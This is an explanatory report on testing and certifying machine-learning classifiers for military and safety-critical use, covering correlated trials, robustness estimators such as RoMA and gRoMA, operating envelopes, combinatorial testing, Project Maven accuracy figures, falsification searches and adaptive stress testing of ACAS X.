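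Drone pictures often come from video, in which successive frames are nearly identical. Suppose 3,000 frames show only 30 vehicles, and the network gets each vehicle either right in every frame or wrong in every frame. The test then amounts to only 30 independent trials, and the limit is one in ten. Salako and Zhao describe similar clusters in other systems, such as a self-driving car that makes several mistakes in a row after a sudden change in driving conditions. When they allowed for doubt about independence in conservative Bayesian inference, they found some scenarios in which a perfect record justified less confidence than a record with some failures, because an unbroken run of successes may be a sign that the trials are correlated.

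Test cases must also appear in the same proportions as in use. If one vehicle in 50 at the front stands under a camouflage net, and the network always mislabels those vehicles, its error rate there is at least 2 per cent. The network could still label 3,000 vehicles correctly in a test set without nets, leading testers to claim an error rate of one in 1,000. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a program's reliability always depends on its environment, and that nobody knows how to convert a figure from one environment to another.

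Labels may also be wrong. If the same people labelled the training and test pictures, and mistook every lorry that soldiers had borrowed for a civilian one, the network will repeat their mistake and the testers will count it as correct. Records from operations are even harder to label, because acting on an output can destroy the evidence. After a strike on a vehicle, the army may never learn what the vehicle was. Salako and Muhammad point out that if a car brakes and no crash follows, braking was not necessarily needed. Analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened if the car had not braked, and the paper's model leaves out uncertainty about the resulting labels.

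After any change to the system, the old trials may no longer count as evidence. Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad fix can make software worse by any amount, and that the only way to gain confidence in a fix seems to be a long run in which it causes no failure. The problem is worse for a neural network because a fix is hard to confine to one error. Salako and Zhao cite work that uses evidence from an old system to assess a new one, but the assessor must have grounds to believe that the new one is no worse.

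The last condition fails when developers use the test set repeatedly. A classifier with a true error rate of one in 1,000 has a 5 per cent chance of labelling all 3,000 vehicles in a test correctly. If a supplier builds 20 such versions and their errors are unrelated, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one gets a perfect score. The supplier can then submit that version with a genuine test report. This can happen even if no version was trained on the test pictures.

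*Probability Hacking and the Design of Trustworthy ML for Signal Processing* (Janssens and Middeldorp, 2026) examines this kind of problem in radar that detects small drones. It uses "probability hacking" to mean adjustments to data or performance measures that make an accuracy figure untrustworthy, and illustrates the term with two invented scenarios. In one, a start-up wins a public tender with a network trained and validated only on fixed-wing drones. Attackers then send a rotary-wing drone to a public event, and the radar misses it. The start-up did not intend to mislead anyone, and its fault was more an unrepresentative test than repeated tuning. In the other scenario, a military buyer demands at least 85 per cent accuracy, and an employee of the manufacturer manipulates the training data to reach that figure. All of the data come from clear weather, and the manufacturer refuses to disclose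 its research design. During a hailstorm, the radar triggers too early and the base is destroyed.

The scenarios show how such failures could happen but not how often they do. Janssens and Middeldorp argue that a fixed accuracy threshold gives suppliers a reason to manipulate the result, and that manipulation is very difficult to discover afterwards. They want suppliers to register the research design in advance and add any later updates. A register would expose the 19 discarded versions of the drone classifier if the supplier filled it in honestly. A buyer that does not want to rely on the supplier's honesty could collect its own test pictures, keep them secret and use them only once.

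### How RoMA and gRoMA work

Levy and Perl propose a way to certify black-box models statistically without billions of trials. An authority first sets an acceptable failure rate and the range of disturbances the system must withstand. The developer then applies two existing tools, RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment) and gRoMA, which extends RoMA to whole categories of input.

RoMA estimates how often small random changes to an input, called perturbations, would produce a wrong label. Scratches on a lens or a disrupted radio link might cause such changes. Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, considered direct counting infeasible because failures are so sparse. Their method measures how close each answer came to being wrong:

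1. Take a picture that the network labels correctly, and set a limit on how much each pixel may change.
2. Make many random variations within the limit (1,000 in most of their experiments) and run the network on them.
3. For each variation, record the highest score that the network gives to any wrong label.
4. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they do not, apply the Box-Cox transformation, which replaces each score x with (xᵏ − 1)/k, or with ln x if k is zero. Software chooses k to bring the scores as close to normal as possible. If the transformed scores fail the check too, stop without a result.
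5. Calculate the mean and standard deviation, and read from the normal curve what share of scores would exceed a chosen threshold.

In one example, the scores had a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059, so the threshold of 0.6 was about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean. About 4 per cent of a normal curve lies beyond that point, which gives a robustness score of about 96 per cent. RoMA does not count a wrong label as a failure if it scores below the threshold, because Levy and Katz expect the system to warn its operator that the answer is uncertain. If the army's drone gives no such warning, a bus labelled military with a score of 0.55 would be a real error that RoMA does not count.

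For gRoMA, Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023), in *gRoMA*, draw a sample of pictures from one category, run RoMA on those that the network labels correctly, and average the results. They then use Hoeffding's inequality to limit the error of that average. If n independent scores lie within a range of width R, the chance that their average exceeds the true average by t or more is at most

exp(−2nt²/R²).

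Researchers tested a network on 100 pictures from each of ten categories, and its robustness scores ranged from 99.52 to 99.91 per cent. They allowed an error of five percentage points and put the chance of a larger error below 0.16 per cent in every category.

That last figure depends on a generous choice of R. A robustness score can lie between 0 and 1, so its guaranteed range has a width of 1, for which the formula gives exp(−0.5), or 61 per cent. Levy and colleagues obtained their much smaller figures by setting the range at five standard deviations on either side, which is estimated from the data and not guaranteed to contain every score.

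The scores also leave out the network's ordinary mistakes, because gRoMA skips any picture that the network gets wrong before alteration. This network mislabelled 6.3 per cent of its unaltered test pictures, so a robustness score of 99.9 per cent is compatible with an error rate of several per cent in use. The output bounds only the additional errors that perturbations cause, although Levy and Perl describe it as an upper bound on the system's true failure rate.

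Their worked example, which contains no measurements, is an automatic braking system with a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. They write that developers can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate in advance how many samples they need for 99 per cent confidence in that target. If each sample is one picture and R is 1, they need ln 100/(2 × 10⁻¹⁸), or about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ pictures. Counting failures instead would take about 4.6 billion trials without a failure.

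### The comparison with exact counts

Levy and Perl support RoMA's accuracy with a comparison in which, they report, its results were within 1 per cent of exact values and took under 16 minutes. The experiment comes from Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Towards Robust LLMs*. They used an algorithm called Exact Count, which divides the space of possible inputs into regions, establishes whether the network is right or wrong throughout each region, and adds up the volumes. It finished within 24 hours on six small artificial networks:

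| Network | Inputs that fail, exact count | Inputs that fail, RoMA | Exact count time (seconds) | RoMA time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2_20 | 20.88% | 20.76% | 794 | 487 |
| 2_56 | 55.44% | 54.44% | 374 | 458 |
| 2_68 | 68.20% | 67.94% | 211 | 466 |
| 5_09 | 10.60% | 9.64% | 2,636 | 467 |
| 5_50 | 50.33% | 50.48% | 3,696 | 486 |
| 5_95 | 95.35% | 95.41% | 3,561 | 444 |

RoMA and Exact Count agree well, but the "under 16 minutes" figure comes from other networks, five versions of the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. Exact Count did not finish on any of those, so RoMA's accuracy on them is unknown.

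Even the most reliable of the six networks failed on more than a tenth of inputs. RoMA underestimated that network's failure rate by almost a percentage point, an error roughly ten million times as large as 10⁻⁹. The comparison shows that RoMA can estimate the rate of common failures, but provides no evidence that it can do so for very rare ones.

RoMA may also be unreliable for rare failures, because it has to extrapolate beyond the scores it samples. On a normal curve, one chance in a billion lies about six standard deviations above the mean, while a sample of 1,000 scores usually reaches only a little beyond three. Suppose one perturbation in a million falls into a small pocket where the network gives wrong answers with high confidence. A sample of 1,000 has about one chance in 1,000 of hitting the pocket. If it misses, the scores may look normally distributed, and RoMA could report a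 failure rate of one in a billion when the true rate is 1,000 times higher. Levy and Perl acknowledge that random sampling can miss such a pocket and falsely certify an unsafe system. The 3/n bound needs no assumption about the curve, but with the same 1,000 samples it can only show that the failure rate is no more than about three in 1,000.

### Where the normal curve does not fit

Scores often fail the normality check. In Levy and Katz's experiments, fewer than 13 per cent of 10,000 test pictures produced normal scores without the transformation. With it, RoMA returned a result for 82 per cent of cases in one experiment and 90 per cent in another. A certifier would need to know what was in the remaining pictures, because an average over the others does not cover them.

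Levy, Ashrov and Katz also tested two language models that classify sentences as positive or negative. When they replaced single characters to imitate typing errors, the scores were not normally distributed, even after transformation. Because the possible errors were limited in number, they could also test them all. RoMA's estimates of 94.44 and 93.94 per cent were close to the true values of 94.61 and 93.84 per cent. But these models failed on about one input in 16, so this result too concerns common failures.

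When the check fails, Levy and Perl suggest narrowing or redefining the range of perturbations until the scores become normal, and flagging whatever remains uncertified. This lets a developer change the test after seeing the result, a practice that Janssens and Middeldorp want registration to expose. The certificate would be sound only for the narrower range, and an army cannot ensure that the disturbances its cameras encounter will stay within it.

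Levy and Perl also make no claim about deliberate attacks. RoMA perturbs inputs at random, as dust or electronic noise might. Excluding attacks may be reasonable for a civil airliner, but an enemy who wants a tank to pass as a civilian lorry will look for the rare pattern that fools the network and paint it on every tank.

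## The operating envelope and failures outside it

A test result holds only for conditions like those of the test, so a commander needs the operating envelope in writing to judge whether a figure from one battlefield applies to another. The University of York's *Verification of the learned model*, a guide for developers of autonomous systems, calls for evidence on every operating scenario they define, so a wider envelope requires more evidence.

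### Writing the envelope down

For the drone classifier, an envelope might fix one camera model, one region and an end date, and let six other things vary within limits:

| Factor | Five levels inside the envelope |
|---|---|
| Ground | desert, farmland, forest, town, snow |
| Weather and light | clear, overcast, rain, dust, dusk |
| Camera angle | five bands, from nearly level to straight down |
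| Distance | five bands, from 200 metres to 2 kilometres |
| Vehicle | bus, lorry, pickup, armoured carrier, tank |
| Concealment | none, tree shade, mud, partial net, full net |

Anything missing from the table is outside the envelope, including night flights, decoys and tanks with their turrets blown off. The classifier may work there, but the army has no evidence that it does. The levels also need measurable limits. If "rain" is not defined in terms of visibility, an operator on a wet morning cannot tell whether the approval applies.

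The Department of Defense's *DTE of AS Guidebook* (2025), on testing autonomous systems, describes two ways such statements go wrong. Its example is a robot arm that must avoid objects while picking up a tool. Engineers who try to be exact list the objects the arm must not touch, but no list can include everything that might turn up in the workspace. Others drop the details as untestable and keep only a requirement too general to guide the designer. The guidebook adds that nobody writing requirements can fully know what situations the system will meet. An army could shorten its list by restricting the drone to intact vehicles in clear weather, but much of the fighting might then fall outside the envelope.

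### Counting the combinations

Six factors with five levels each give 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. Supporting a claim of at most one error in 1,000 takes about 3,000 pictures without an error, so doing this separately for every combination would take about 47 million pictures. Even a claim of at most one error in ten, at 30 pictures per combination, would take 468,750. A seventh factor with five levels would multiply both totals by five.

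Engineers can test many machines at a few points and interpolate. If an aircraft is stable at 300 and 400 knots, aerodynamics gives them reason to expect that it will be stable at 350. Department of Defense testers write that they can comprehensively test a system with very many possible states only when someone can describe its performance well enough to interpolate like this. They add that machine learning lacks the theory needed to do so. A network that labels buses correctly from 400 and 600 metres may still fail at 500.

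### What combinatorial testing can reduce

Combinatorial testing reduces the number of cells by covering every combination of levels within each small group of factors, such as each pair, instead of across all six. The six factors form 15 pairs with 25 combinations each, or 375 in total. Each cell covers 15 of these, so 25 well-chosen cells are enough.

To choose them, number the levels of each factor from 0 to 4. Pick any level a for the ground and any level b for the weather, then set the other four factors to a + b, a + 2b, a + 3b and a + 4b, keeping only the remainder after division by five. There are 25 choices of a and b. The levels of any two factors are enough to work out a and b, so every pair of levels occurs exactly once. Similar constructions cover larger groups of factors:

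| What the test covers | Combinations to cover | Cells needed | Share of all cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair of levels | 375 | 25 | 0.16% |
| Every group of three | 2,500 | 125 | 0.8% |
| Every group of four | 9,375 | 625 | 4% |
| Every group of five | 18,750 | 3,125 | 20% |
| All six together | 15,625 | 15,625 | 100% |

The 25-cell test always includes a vehicle under a full net in snow, but if the network fails only under a full net in snow at dusk, the test has a one-in-five chance of including that combination.

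This method often works well for conventional software, where most known bugs appear every time a few particular settings coincide. A neural network may be wrong in a given cell only once in ten pictures, so one picture per cell will usually miss the problem. The method reduces the number of cells to test, but not the number of pictures needed to measure the error rate in each. If the army tested 25 cells with 3,000 pictures each, it would need 75,000 pictures and would still have to guess about the other 15,600 cells, though it would know a good deal about the 25. It would also learn nothing about factors that nobody listed, or about differences within a level, such as those between a pine plantation and a jungle.

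The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI-enabled systems, lists combinatorial testing as one suitable technique. It also suggests measuring which interactions of features occur in the operational environment but not in the test set, a check that a buyer could run on a supplier's existing data. If the supplier's pictures contain 300 of the 375 pairs, the buyer can ask for pictures showing the missing 75.

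The manual requires testers to define the operational space and give a rationale for the system's performance across all of it. When they have tested so few of the cells, they must rely mostly on that rationale, but they can choose carefully which cells to test. The Department of Defense interprets an international declaration on military AI, endorsed by 58 states, as calling for robust tests of the most dangerous uses as well as the most common ones. For the drone, that would mean testing with extra pictures of buses in towns.

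### Distribution shift and shortcut learning

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained or tested on and those it meets in use. Even when none of the conditions is new, a change in how often each occurs can raise the error rate. Suppose the classifier is wrong on 1 per cent of vehicles on sand and 40 per cent on snow. The overall error rate is 1.4 per cent if one vehicle in 100 is on snow, and 20.5 per cent if half are. An army can recalculate the total for a new region only if it recorded the two rates separately, which requires a test set that includes snow.

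The correct label can also change while the picture stays the same. Once soldiers start travelling in civilian buses, "civilian" may be the wrong label for a picture that looks just like thousands of correctly labelled ones.

In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, civil aviation engineers Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) say that performance on unseen data can be guaranteed only if the conditions of use match those of development. They therefore want a run-time monitor to check for departures from those conditions.

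Shortcut learning is one reason a network may fail abruptly in new conditions. Training strengthens any feature that lowers the loss, whether or not it is relevant to the intended task. If nearly all the military vehicles in the training pictures stood on dirt tracks and nearly all the civilian ones on tarmac, the network could score well by classifying the road surface. Held-out pictures from the same collection would not reveal this, because road surface would predict vehicle type there too. Testers would need pictures of buses on dirt and tanks on tarmac. Manual 5000.101 provides for an independent test set that developers never see and that includes examples from outside the training distribution. Even so, someone would have to suspect that the network relies on road surface before thinking to collect those particular pictures.

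The usual illustration, about an army whose tank-finding network turned out to have learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, is probably a legend. Gwern's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions dating back to 1992 but found no primary source. In some versions the network detects the time of day from shadows, and in another it detects how the film was developed. Gwern thinks the story probably began with a speculative question that Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s. A newer example, a network that told wolves from dogs by the snow behind them, did exist, but its makers trained it badly on purpose to see whether people would notice. Gwern regards the underlying problem as real but thinks the tank story exaggerates it.

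### The Air Force recogniser of 2021

Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (2021) reports a better-documented failure. Major General Daniel Simpson described a test of an experimental program for finding surface-to-surface missiles. The program did well with data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at an oblique angle. When testers gave it data from a different sensor, which looked almost straight down at several missiles, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

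The 90 per cent in the headline was the program's own confidence in its answers. Simpson did not say that the testers had expected it to be right that often. Air Force Times later wrote that the 25 per cent result occurred "in real conditions", but the original account describes a test. Simpson did not give the number of trials, and the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so his account does not show which change caused the poor result.

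A classifier's confidence scores matter as much as its accuracy. If the scores are reliable, labels scored 0.9 are right nine times in ten, so an army might tell its analysts to check only the labels that score below 0.9. With a program like Simpson's, that rule would let most of the errors through as soon as the camera changed.

### Maven's accuracy by terrain and weather

Project Maven is the Pentagon programme that began in 2017 to apply image recognition to drone footage. Its published accuracy figures come from journalists:

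| Conditions | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|
| Tanks, various kinds of imagery | about 60% (soldiers: 84%) |
| Tanks in snow | 30% |
| The Philippines, against a mostly green background | 30% or lower |
| Ukraine, before retraining | 10–30% |

*NYT*, a Kyiv Independent article (York, 2024), relayed the first two rows from Bloomberg. The others come from an interview in The Wire China with Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a history of the project. She said algorithms trained in the desert failed in the Philippines because the objects and the background were different. In Ukraine, she said, they could not recognise objects in snow or distinguish tanks that had lost their turrets, so they could not assess battle damage.

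These numbers drop sharply outside familiar conditions, but they are poor measurements. None includes the number of pictures or the false-alarm rate, and "accuracy" may not mean the same thing in every row. Manson also said the team struggled to test its algorithms partly because it had no baseline for human performance, which is a reason for caution about the 84 per cent.

The figures are also out of date. After the failures in Ukraine, the team collected new satellite images, and suppliers retrained the algorithms. Scores began to recover, though Manson did not say how far. In 2023 the team began collecting images of Chinese ships, and it later showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that could recognise a Chinese destroyer. However, Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that spray on the lens of a small drone boat could make the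 algorithm lose a ship it was tracking.

More recent official and expert accounts are favourable but give no accuracy figures. *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, a web page from NGA, the US agency that has run Maven's image recognition, lists "improving the accuracy of our models to meet or exceed human detection" among the objectives it has helped with, but does not specify the terrain or weather. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that the wider targeting platform helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. It also reports that the platform's performance has improved dramatically since an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024. That assessment found that about 20 people using the platform could match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion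 of Iraq. This comparison measures output per person, which can rise without targets being identified more accurately.

### An opponent who chooses the conditions

The maker of a civil product can estimate how often each condition will occur. If condition i occurs with probability pᵢ and has error rate eᵢ, the overall error rate is the sum of pᵢeᵢ over all conditions. A cell with a high error rate therefore adds little to the overall rate if it is rare. Suppose the classifier has an error rate of 0.1 per cent in 15,624 cells and 80 per cent in the last one. If all cells were equally common, the overall rate would be about 0.105 per cent, which a civil regulator might accept.

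An enemy who discovers the bad cell can put every tank in it. The army then faces an error rate of 80 per cent, although the drone hasn't changed. In war, the relevant error rate is therefore closer to the largest eᵢ that the enemy can find and exploit. The enemy's options are still limited, because nets take time to put up and an enemy that needs snow has to wait for it.

Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting in Ukraine captures fewer than half of targets "because they are all still camouflaged". He thinks the technology works well in massive offensives, where the attacker does not hide. His estimate comes without test data, but he sells such drones and has little reason to understate what they can do.

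Opponents can also interfere with the inputs. The Department of Defense's guide to autonomous systems warns of false or jammed data links, and of small changes that can deceive a machine-learning component. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, suggests that programme offices share models of adversary threats with testers. This would extend the envelope to countermeasures that intelligence officers already know about, but not to those the enemy invents after encountering the drone, so test results lose value as the enemy gains experience.

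### When the model, the sensor or the enemy changes

After suppliers retrained Maven's algorithms on pictures from Ukraine, testers would have had to repeat the desert tests to find out whether the earlier results still held. Manual 5000.101 warns that training can produce different models from the same data, and that compressing a model to fit another computer may affect its behaviour. Repeating a test on stored pictures takes little effort.

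A new camera makes those stored pictures less useful. The network is the same, but its inputs differ from those it was tested on, so testers need new pictures or a good argument that the difference is harmless. A new enemy tactic may affect only part of the evidence. If the enemy adopts a new type of camouflage net, testers must redo the test cells for concealed vehicles, but the results for unconcealed vehicles may stand.

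US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires checks that changes made after initial operational testing have not degraded critical safety features. The service that owns the weapon must also monitor for changes in design or environment that call for more tests. Manual 5000.101 lists new sensors, new data feeds and a changing threat as reasons to re-evaluate a system. It requires the programme manager to set the criteria that will trigger testing after fielding, but leaves the thresholds to each programme.

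For the drone, an army could have analysts verify a random sample of 200 labels each month. At an error rate of 1 per cent, they should find about two mistakes. If six or more mistakes triggered a re-test, fewer than one month in 50 would bring a re-test even though the error rate was still 1 per cent. If the error rate rose to 5 per cent, the sample would trigger a re-test in more than nine months out of ten, but a rise to 2 per cent would trigger one in only about one month in five. These figures assume that the analysts can find out what each vehicle really was.

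Triggers work only if someone notices the change. On 28 February 2026 a US cruise missile hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. The building had stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound until a wall separated the two sometime between 2013 and 2016. People briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that US Central Command had used outdated intelligence to create the coordinates, Air Force Times reported. Former officials blamed the error on people, not AI. An expiry date on that intelligence could have prompted a check, which a new sensor or software version would not have done.

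Test evidence can have an expiry date too, although Manual 5000.101 does not set one. The date should depend on how fast the conditions change. Results for unconcealed tanks might hold for years, because armies replace tanks slowly, while results for camouflage might need renewing every few months. Evidence can also go out of date because the system itself changes. The Department of Defense notes that some autonomous systems may receive software updates weekly or even daily, and an agent that keeps a memory can change with every use. If a full re-test of the drone takes a month and the supplier sends a new version every week, the army must either hold versions back or fly one that nobody has fully tested.

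## Searching for cases that refute a safety claim

An enemy will look for conditions in which the drone fails, and testers can look for them first. Random tests usually miss a failure that occurs only under a rare combination of conditions, so testers also use search programs, which run the system in simulation and choose conditions that bring it closer to failure. This method requires a safety claim precise enough that a single case could refute it.

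### Claims that one case can defeat

"The classifier is robust" is too vague to refute. If the network mislabels a muddy bus at dusk, the supplier can reply that the claim didn't cover mud or dusk. A better claim would be: "In daylight, from 200 metres to 2 kilometres, the classifier never gives an unconcealed bus a score above 0.9 for 'military'." This claim has conditions, a measure and a threshold, so one unconcealed bus that scores 0.93 under those conditions refutes it.

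Testing a claim by searching for cases that refute it is an idea from the philosopher Karl Popper. *A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) explains that observation cannot verify that all ravens are black, but one white raven refutes the claim. The paper adds that a single observation may come from a faulty instrument, so testers should repeat it, and that Popper's idea does not directly extend to claims about probability. For example, one mislabelled bus does not refute the claim that a classifier mislabels at most one bus in 1,000. Testers can still agree in advance on a result that would count against the claim. If the true rate were exactly one in 1,000, seven or more errors in 3,000 independent trials would occur only about 3 per cent of the time, so the army could treat seven or more errors as a refutation.

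Passing an easy test does little to support a claim. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) adopts the philosopher Deborah Mayo's concept of a severe test, one that would very probably have detected the flaw if it existed. For example, three thousand pictures of clean buses in sunshine would not severely test a claim about muddy buses.

Assurance cases often start with a vague claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the example that a system is "acceptably safe for document summarisation" in approved settings, and treats this as a placeholder for more specific claims. It also describes comparative claims, such as the claim that a system is at least as safe as the previous version on named benchmarks. Testers can refute a comparative claim, but it provides little assurance if the previous version was dangerous.

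### How a falsification search works

Falsification is a search for a run of the system that violates a requirement. It suits behaviour that unfolds over time, such as flight. Suppose the drone must always stay more than 500 metres from a friendly aircraft during a ten-minute mission. Engineers can write this in signal temporal logic, a notation for requirements on quantities that change over time:

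G[0,600] (d > 500).

Here d is the distance in metres, and G ("globally") means that the condition must hold at every moment from 0 to 600 seconds. With F ("eventually") instead of G, it would have to hold only once.

The notation comes with a score for how nearly a run breaks the requirement. At each moment the margin is d − 500. Because the requirement must hold throughout, the score for the run is the smallest margin:

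ρ = min (d(t) − 500), for t from 0 to 600.

If the required separation is 500 metres, a run with a closest approach of 620 metres scores +120, and one with a closest approach of 430 metres scores −70. Any negative score refutes the safety claim. For conditions joined by "and", the score is the smaller of the two, and for "or" it is the larger. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives the rule that two aircraft must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. Either gap is enough to keep them safe, so the score at each moment is the larger of the two margins. At 400 feet horizontally and 180 feet vertically, the score is +80. If the vertical gap shrinks to 60 feet, the score falls to −40.

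The search then runs in a loop:

1. Testers choose what may vary and within what limits, such as the wind, the friendly aircraft's turns and the delay in the drone's data link.
2. A simulator flies the drone under one set of values and records the distance.
3. A monitoring program calculates the score.
4. An optimiser, a program that looks for low values, uses the scores so far to pick the next set.
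5. The loop ends when a score is negative or the budget runs out.

Suppose a link delay of two seconds scores +120 metres and a delay of four seconds scores +45. Both runs pass, but the falling score is a reason to try longer delays. An optimiser that only moved to lower scores could get stuck at a local minimum and miss lower scores elsewhere, so some methods occasionally accept a higher score. Simulated annealing accepts one with probability exp(−β × the increase in score). With β = 0.02, it would accept a move that raises the score by 50 metres about 37 per cent of the time.

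None of this requires access to the system's code or weights, so a certifier with only black-box access can do it.

### Language models as search tools

A conventional optimiser has no information to guide its first run, because it uses only numbers and not what they stand for. In *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026) replaced the optimiser with gpt-5-mini, a small and now dated OpenAI model. They gave it the requirement and the names of the inputs and outputs. After each run, they added the output values and the moment that determined the score.

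In one benchmark, a simulated car must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. Full throttle at first and none later gave a peak of 119.6 in that time, for a score of +0.42, while full throttle throughout broke the limit at 120.2 and scored −0.21. Random search found no violation in ten attempts of up to 1,500 simulations each, whereas the language model found one in its first simulation every time. The language model also needed only one simulation on a model of the F-16 fighter's ground-avoidance system, where random search again found nothing. It was the best tool or tied for best on 14 of 21 requirements.

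On four other requirements the language model found no violation, although an existing tool called FReaK found one in every attempt. Random search occasionally succeeded on two of those four. The language model was allowed fewer simulations, 100 per attempt. Also, two of the four requirements concerned the car's gears, which change in whole steps, so the score stayed flat and didn't show where to search next. The approach also depends on informative names. When Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues withheld the names and the requirement from a smaller model, it needed about 25 simulations on average to make the car exceed 120, compared with 1.4 when it had them.

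Language models can also prepare the tests. *LLM-Agents Driven Automated Simulation Testing and Analysis of small Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (Duvvuru, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of language-model agents that support simulated flight tests of small drones. In trials with two flight controllers, PX4 and ArduPilot, the agents widened the range of scenarios and reduced manual work. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) uses language models at an earlier stage, to draft the formal specifications. Someone needs to read those drafts closely, because if a model wrote F instead of G in the 500-metre rule, the drone would have to keep its distance at only one moment, and almost every flight would pass.

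### Adaptive stress testing of ACAS X

A falsification search may return an unrealistic failure. If the friendly aircraft can turn in any direction, the optimiser may have it chase the drone and ram it. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure instead. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applies the method to prototypes of ACAS X. The FAA was developing ACAS X to replace TCAS, the cockpit system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close.

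The method trains a program to act as an opponent. At every time step the program chooses a disturbance, such as a turn by one of the aircraft, and receives a reward:

- during the encounter, the logarithm of that disturbance's probability;
- at the end, a fixed bonus if the aircraft nearly collided, or otherwise a penalty equal to the distance by which they missed.

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, since ln a + ln b = ln(ab). The total therefore rises with the probability of the whole sequence, so the program ranks the more likely of two near collisions higher.

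The FAA supplied ACAS X as a compiled program whose internal state the team could not see. The search controlled only the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. It could replay any encounter and branch off from any point by re-entering the same seeds.

In the two-aircraft tests, a statistical model based on US radar records simulated the pilots' normal flying. The simulated pilots followed every instruction perfectly, responding to the first after five seconds and to later ones after three, and the sensors had no noise. A near collision meant that aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found a near collision in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, random simulation found none.

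Several near collisions happened because the aircraft crossed in altitude before a pilot responded. The aircraft told to climb was by then the lower one, and climbed towards the other. In some three-aircraft encounters, each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, and all three followed the same climb rate and gained no vertical separation. The developers already knew this could happen and were working on it. Other failures required such aggressive flying that the team thought they were even rarer than the model predicted.

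The 18 per cent is not a failure rate, because the team started from encounters likely to end in a near-collision and then steered them towards one. In nearly six million simulated encounters without steering, a later prototype had a near-collision probability of about 1.7 in 10,000, compared with 2.2 in 10,000 for TCAS.

The team also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and searched for encounters in which only one of them failed. They kept the ten highest-scoring paths from each of 2,700 starting positions, or 27,000 in total. ACAS X alone failed in 28 of these paths. When the team reversed the search, TCAS alone failed in 39. Paths from the same starting position are closely related, so the number of starting positions that led to these failures is more informative. It was 10 for ACAS X and 22 for TCAS. An army could use the same method to compare each new version of the drone's software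 with the last.

Lee and colleagues passed their findings to the developers and write that understanding the remaining risk was important for certification. RTCA, a US standards body, accepted ACAS X in September 2018. But Lee and colleagues judged which failures were likely by assuming that pilots do not want to collide. An enemy pilot may choose a manoeuvre that is very rare in civil traffic. For hostile action, it makes more sense to search for any failure that the enemy is physically able to cause.

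### Turning a search into a failure rate

Importance sampling uses deliberately difficult runs to estimate how often a system fails in normal use. Let p(x) be the probability of conditions x in use and q(x) their probability in the test. Testers choose q so that dangerous conditions are common, then weight each failure by p/q to correct for this. With N runs, the estimate is

P ≈ (1/N) × the sum of p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ) over the runs that fail.

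Suppose long dropouts of the data link affect one flight in 100,000, and testers raise this rate to one in ten in simulation. Of 1,000 simulated flights, 100 have a long dropout, and in 50 of those the drone comes within 500 metres of the friendly aircraft. Each failure has a weight of 10⁻⁵/10⁻¹ = 10⁻⁴. The estimated failure rate is 50 × 10⁻⁴/1,000, or one in 200,000 flights. With ordinary sampling, testers would need 200,000 simulated flights on average to see one failure.

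The estimate is only as accurate as p. If an enemy jams the link so that long dropouts affect one flight in 1,000, the same 50 failures imply a rate of one in 2,000, which is a hundred times higher. No sample of peacetime flights can supply that value of p.

The estimate also assumes that failures are confined to long dropouts. The other 900 flights had a weight of about 1.1 each, so one failure among them would have raised the estimate to roughly one in 900. By the 3/n bound, 900 flights without a failure cannot rule out a rate of one in 300 in ordinary conditions. Testers therefore need q to be high wherever failures occur, but they do not know beforehand where that is. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) describes adaptive methods that use each batch of results to improve q for the next. If the early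 batches miss a type of failure, later ones may concentrate on the wrong conditions.

### What an unsuccessful search establishes

If a search runs 10,000 simulated flights and every score is positive, testers know that the simulated drone kept its distance in those 10,000 flights. They cannot apply the 3/n bound, because the optimiser chose the flights rather than drawing them at random from the conditions of use. It may have used 9,000 of them to explore one region where scores were only slightly lower.

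In 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters, Lee and colleagues found no near collision, and they say it is uncertain whether none was possible or the search missed it. The comparison of language models with other tools shows that this doubt is justified, because a certifier who had used only the language model would have found nothing wrong on four requirements that another tool could violate every time. In *Part-X*, a paper from Arizona State University and the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021) regard the lack of any guarantee as a major limitation that keeps falsification out of certification procedures. The failures found in the ACAS X work did, however, help with certification.

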